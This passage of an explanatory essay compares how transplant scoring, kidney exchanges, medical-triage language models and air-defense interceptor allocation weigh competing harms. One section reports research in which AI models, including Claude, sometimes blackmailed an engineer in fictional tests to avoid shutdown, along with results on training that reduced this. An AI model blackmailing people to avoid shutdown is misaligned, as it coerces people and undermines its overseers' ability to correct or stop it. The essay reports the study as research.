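Correcting the age problem has taken much longer. In September 2025, a draft of the official review recommended an appeals process and a need-based score that would no longer use age as an unadjusted factor, according to *NLOS*, a response by PSC Support, a charity for people with a liver disease that often begins in early adulthood. The charity complained that the NHS had still not made some agreed changes after more than five years. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Summary from Statistics and Clinical Research* shows that its statisticians were still examining the effects of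 the recommendations in November 2025.

### Training that didn't cover the conditions of use

The Army put Patriot into crowded airspace with engagement logic from a system built for nuclear war. AI researchers have studied similar mismatches for years. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) pointed out that designers write an objective with certain situations in mind, and a machine following it can behave badly in others, such as when a robot meets a new type of terrain.

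Something similar happened at Anthropic with its language model, Claude. In tests using fictional dilemmas, Claude and other companies' models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded that this behavior in the Claude 4 models came largely from a gap in their safety training, which consisted almost entirely of conversations. That training had been enough when people mostly chatted with Claude, but not once the model could also act through software tools.

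They then compared ways to close the gap, mostly by giving Claude Sonnet 4 further training:

| Added training | Misbehavior in the tests |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples of good behavior in cases like the tests | 15% |
| Similar examples that also gave ethical reasons | About 3% |
| A larger set of the examples with reasons | About 1% |
| Advice to users facing their own ethical dilemmas | About the same as the larger set |

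Training on the advice worked with one twenty-eighth as much text as training on cases like the tests, even though the advice was unlike the tests. It also improved behavior on a separate, broader assessment, while training on cases like the tests mostly improved the test results. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on such cases, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

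These results are of little help in choosing weights for interceptors. None of the tests involved rationing, and a fixed formula can't learn from reasons. Kutasov and colleagues also don't believe their methods would stop a model from learning to exploit a badly written reward. Their finding about testing is more useful for air defense. A system can do very well on drills that resemble its training without becoming safer elsewhere, so a test of an allocation rule should include attacks, maps and air traffic that its designers didn't have in mind.

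### Weights that nobody chose

Language models now give medical advice, which requires deciding how much danger justifies a trip to the hospital. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, worked out the relative weights that this advice gives to missed emergencies and unnecessary visits. They gave models written descriptions of patients and asked for the probability that each one needed emergency care. In a separate conversation, they asked whether to send the patient to an emergency department. If a model recommends going whenever the probability is above 20 percent, for example, its advice implies that a missed emergency is four times as bad as an unnecessary visit. The 20 percent is the threshold $F/(F+H)$ from earlier, where $F$ is the harm of an unnecessary visit and $H$ is the harm of a missed emergency.

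Yamin and colleagues started from a study of ChatGPT Health, a consumer service that recognized only 48 percent of emergencies and unnecessarily sent about 10 percent of other patients to the hospital. The other models they highlight recognized 94 to 100 percent of emergencies but unnecessarily sent 12 to 28 percent of other patients to the hospital. All the models, including the one reportedly behind ChatGPT Health, were good at ranking patients by risk.

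The cases included 64 emergencies and 512 non-emergencies. Even taking the worst figure from each range, another model would have caught about 29 more emergencies than ChatGPT Health, but also led to about 92 more unnecessary visits. ChatGPT Health's results were therefore better only for someone who thinks an unnecessary visit is at least about a third as bad as a missed emergency.

When the prompt didn't specify a priority, the 18 model configurations in the study ranged from a moderate to a strong emphasis on safety. The emphasis also changed with how much a model reasoned before answering. A hospital that switched to a newer model, or to a cheaper setting, could therefore change its medical priorities without anyone deciding to.

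Stating the priority in plain words usually helped. Yamin and colleagues tried seven ratios of harms, from treating an unnecessary visit as 100 times worse than a missed emergency to the reverse. GPT-5.4 followed the instructions closely. Claude models adjusted in the right direction but not far enough, and GPT-5-mini hardly adjusted unless it reasoned first. The results were similar when the prompt gave a probability threshold instead of a ratio. This is some evidence that stated weights have a similar effect when worded differently, but it comes from only one alternative phrasing.

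Wrong weights probably don't explain everything that went wrong with ChatGPT Health. Telling the model reportedly behind it to treat a missed emergency as five or ten times worse raised the share of emergencies it caught by about half, with no increase in unnecessary visits. If only the weights had been wrong, more caution should have caused more unnecessary visits. Yamin and colleagues suggest that the service may not have applied any consistent weights. They couldn't test this directly because the version in the original study was no longer available and OpenAI had not disclosed its instructions.

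The study also considers patients one at a time, so it doesn't show whom a model would choose if there were only one bed. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026), which examines how language models allocate medical resources, notes that studies of kidney allocation found people's answers about choosing between patients to be diverse and unstable.

### Asking people for the weights

One remedy for unexamined weights is to ask the public. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman et al., 2020) tried this for kidney exchanges, in which patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors. An algorithm looks for the swaps that allow the most transplants, and several sets of swaps often tie. The researchers asked people to choose between imaginary patients who differed in age, drinking habits and other health problems, then turned the answers into weights used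 only to break ties. In simulations, this changed who got kidneys without reducing the number of transplants.

They estimated the weights with a standard model in which the chance that a person picks patient $i$ over patient $j$ is

$$\frac{w_i}{w_i + w_j}$$

If 80 of 100 people choose one patient, that patient's weight is four times the other's, even if all 80 thought it was a close call. The weights therefore partly measure how many people agree, not only how strongly they feel. This matters less when the weights are used to break ties than it would if they were used to decide how many interceptors to fire.

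The United States used a similar exercise to redesign its lung allocation system, which took effect in 2023. The national transplant network asked patients, doctors and others to compare goals two at a time, and considered their answers when it set the weights. The score gives 25 percent to medical urgency, 25 percent to expected survival after the transplant and 20 percent to whether the patient is a child. The rest goes to factors such as blood type, height and distance. Within months, the network had to change the points for blood type because patients with type O were at a disadvantage. It couldn't learn from people's answers about goals how the weights would interact with the actual supply of lungs.

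The main objection to averaging preferences is that it can entrench prejudice. Averaging many answers cancels individual quirks but preserves any bias that most people share. If most Israelis thought that unrecognized villages deserved less protection, a careful national survey would produce a low weight for those villages, and officials could present the result as democratic. The survey also wouldn't show whether such a weight was legal.

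*Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020) estimates the range of preferences in the population and draws a new set of weights from that range each time the algorithm runs, instead of using a single average. Minority views therefore sometimes determine the outcome, but prejudiced views would sometimes determine it too.

Consultation can also be slow. Narayanan and colleagues recommend *Voices in the Code*, a book about how the public helped shape an American kidney allocation algorithm and found flaws that its developers had missed. The process took ten years, during which a much worse system stayed in use.

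### Guaranteed shares and fixed priorities

Another remedy is to protect some people with a firm rule, regardless of the weights. The UK liver scheme does this for patients with "variant syndromes", conditions for which a benefit score is less suitable. The computer offers one liver in ten, chosen at random, to this group first, and waiting time helps decide which patient gets it. In the scheme's first ninety months, excluding the first wave of the pandemic, 491 of 4,910 livers were offered to the group first. Many of the 491 went elsewhere after doctors declined them, but 209 patients in the group received transplants, about 8 percent of the total for the two groups.

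A fixed share can become outdated. Variant syndrome patients made up about 5 percent of adults joining the non-emergency list in 2020–21 and 10 percent in 2024–25, so the same guaranteed share was half as large relative to their numbers in the later period.

A firm rule can also give priority to the wrong people. Until December 2026, the UK offered hearts from donors aged 16 or older to adults before children, and children waited five times as long as adults. The News International's *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash* (2026) reports that pressure from doctors and families led NHS Blood and Transplant to give children much higher priority. The old rule was easy to understand, so critics knew what to ask for, whereas an age bias that comes from the length of a follow-up period is harder to object to.

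An air defense system could guarantee every inhabited place a minimum chance of protection, then use the weights to allocate the remaining interceptors. This would help a small village that would otherwise always lose interceptors to a nearby city, but as with the minimums in Norkin's model, a defense that is short of interceptors may be unable to meet every guarantee. It also wouldn't help a village that planners had left off the list of inhabited places.

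### Treating the stated objective as evidence

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed a remedy for that kind of omission. Instead of taking an objective literally, a machine would treat it as evidence of what the designer wanted in the situations the designer had in mind. The method assumes that designers tend to choose objectives that work well in those situations, as *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) explains. In symbols,

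$$P(\tilde r \mid r^*) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, V_{r^*}(\tilde r)\big)$$

Here $r^*$ is what the designer wants and $\tilde r$ is the objective the designer writes down. $V_{r^*}(\tilde r)$ is how good the resulting behavior is in the expected situations, judged by $r^*$, and $\beta$ is how reliably the designer picks a good objective. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible $r^*$ given $\tilde r$.

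Suppose planners write an asset list before a war, and a camp for displaced families later appears on land the list omits. Because there were no such camps to consider, the planners would have written the same list whether or not they cared about them. The omission is therefore no evidence that the camp is unimportant. If the software initially assigns equal probability to the camp's weight being 0 or 2, it should use the average, 1. It would then defend the camp when interceptors are plentiful and give priority to a village with a weight of 4 when they aren't.

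Someone still has to choose the starting probabilities, which is a similar value judgment. In the 2017 paper's experiments, the machine also acted cautiously when it was unsure of the objective, and the results suggested that the method could reduce harmful side effects. A robot can drive around unfamiliar ground, but a defense with too few interceptors has no equally safe choice, because protecting a camp that may be empty can leave a town unprotected.

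Yamin and colleagues recommend that a system with unclear priorities should ask, or apply a clearly stated default that puts safety first. An air defense crew has no time for questions once a missile is in flight, but software could compare its map with recent aerial photographs each morning and ask about any new buildings.

### Finding the weight that would change a decision

A sensitivity test changes one input and checks whether the decision changes. Yamin and colleagues recommend testing models across a range of priorities instead of judging them only by their default. For a single decision, the result can be one number, the point at which the decision changes. If a patient has a 10 percent chance of needing emergency care, the advice changes when a missed emergency is judged nine times as bad as an unnecessary visit. For the silent aircraft that was 72 percent likely to be hostile, firing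 is the better choice unless shooting down a friendly aircraft is more than about 2.6 times as bad as letting an attacker through, a threshold that a commander can debate without understanding the software.

The liver scheme is good evidence that such tests find real faults. Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old patient, asked the NHS how the score worked and was repeatedly told she wouldn't understand. She then found a web app that calculates the score, built by the surgeon and data scientist Ewen Harrison and colleagues, and saw how strongly the score favored older patients. According to Narayanan and colleagues, the problem with cancer also couldn't be seen in the formulas, and researchers found it only when they ran simulated patients through them.

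However, a sensitivity test can only vary what is already in the model, and it can't determine which side of the flip point is right.

### Recording who goes without

To find people whom the rule has failed, an organization needs records of what happened to everyone who needed help. NHS Blood and Transplant publishes how many patients joined the liver transplant list, how many got a transplant, and how many died or became too ill while waiting. Of the adults who joined the non-emergency list in 2023–24, 61 percent received a transplant within a year. It also counts repeated offers, including those to one patient who was offered 34 livers.

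Outsiders can use records like these to check whether a scheme is working, but totals can hide what happens to a particular group. The summary doesn't break down deaths on the list by age, for example. The records also leave out patients whose doctors never put them on the list.

An air defense could keep a similar log of the threats it let through. Records of this kind could settle the dispute over the Bedouin villages. Nobody has published a test of whether such a log improves a defense's decisions, and the liver scheme shows that good records don't guarantee quick changes.

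### Where the comparison with air defense breaks down

Publishing the formula for the liver score helps patients and does little harm, because there is no enemy who could use it to choose whom to attack. Asset weights have to stay secret because an enemy could use them to find the targets a defense values least. Remedies that depend on openness, such as a public calculator, would therefore have to be limited to auditors and others with security clearance. Some other remedies are more useful when there is an enemy. For example, drawing weights at random would make a defense harder to predict as well as giving minority views some influence.

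Transplant services also get much better feedback than air and missile defenses do. NHS Blood and Transplant had about 6,600 transplants in ninety months and can check whether each recipient survived. A defense may face only a few large attacks, each unlike the last, and it often can't tell what would have happened if it had used its interceptors differently.

An unequal result is also weaker evidence of a mistake in air defense than in health care. The hospitals that used the cost algorithm wanted to find the sickest patients, so selecting healthier white patients over sicker Black patients was clearly an error. A commander who protects a port more than a crowded neighborhood may be following a lawful government's order, and that order may be secret.
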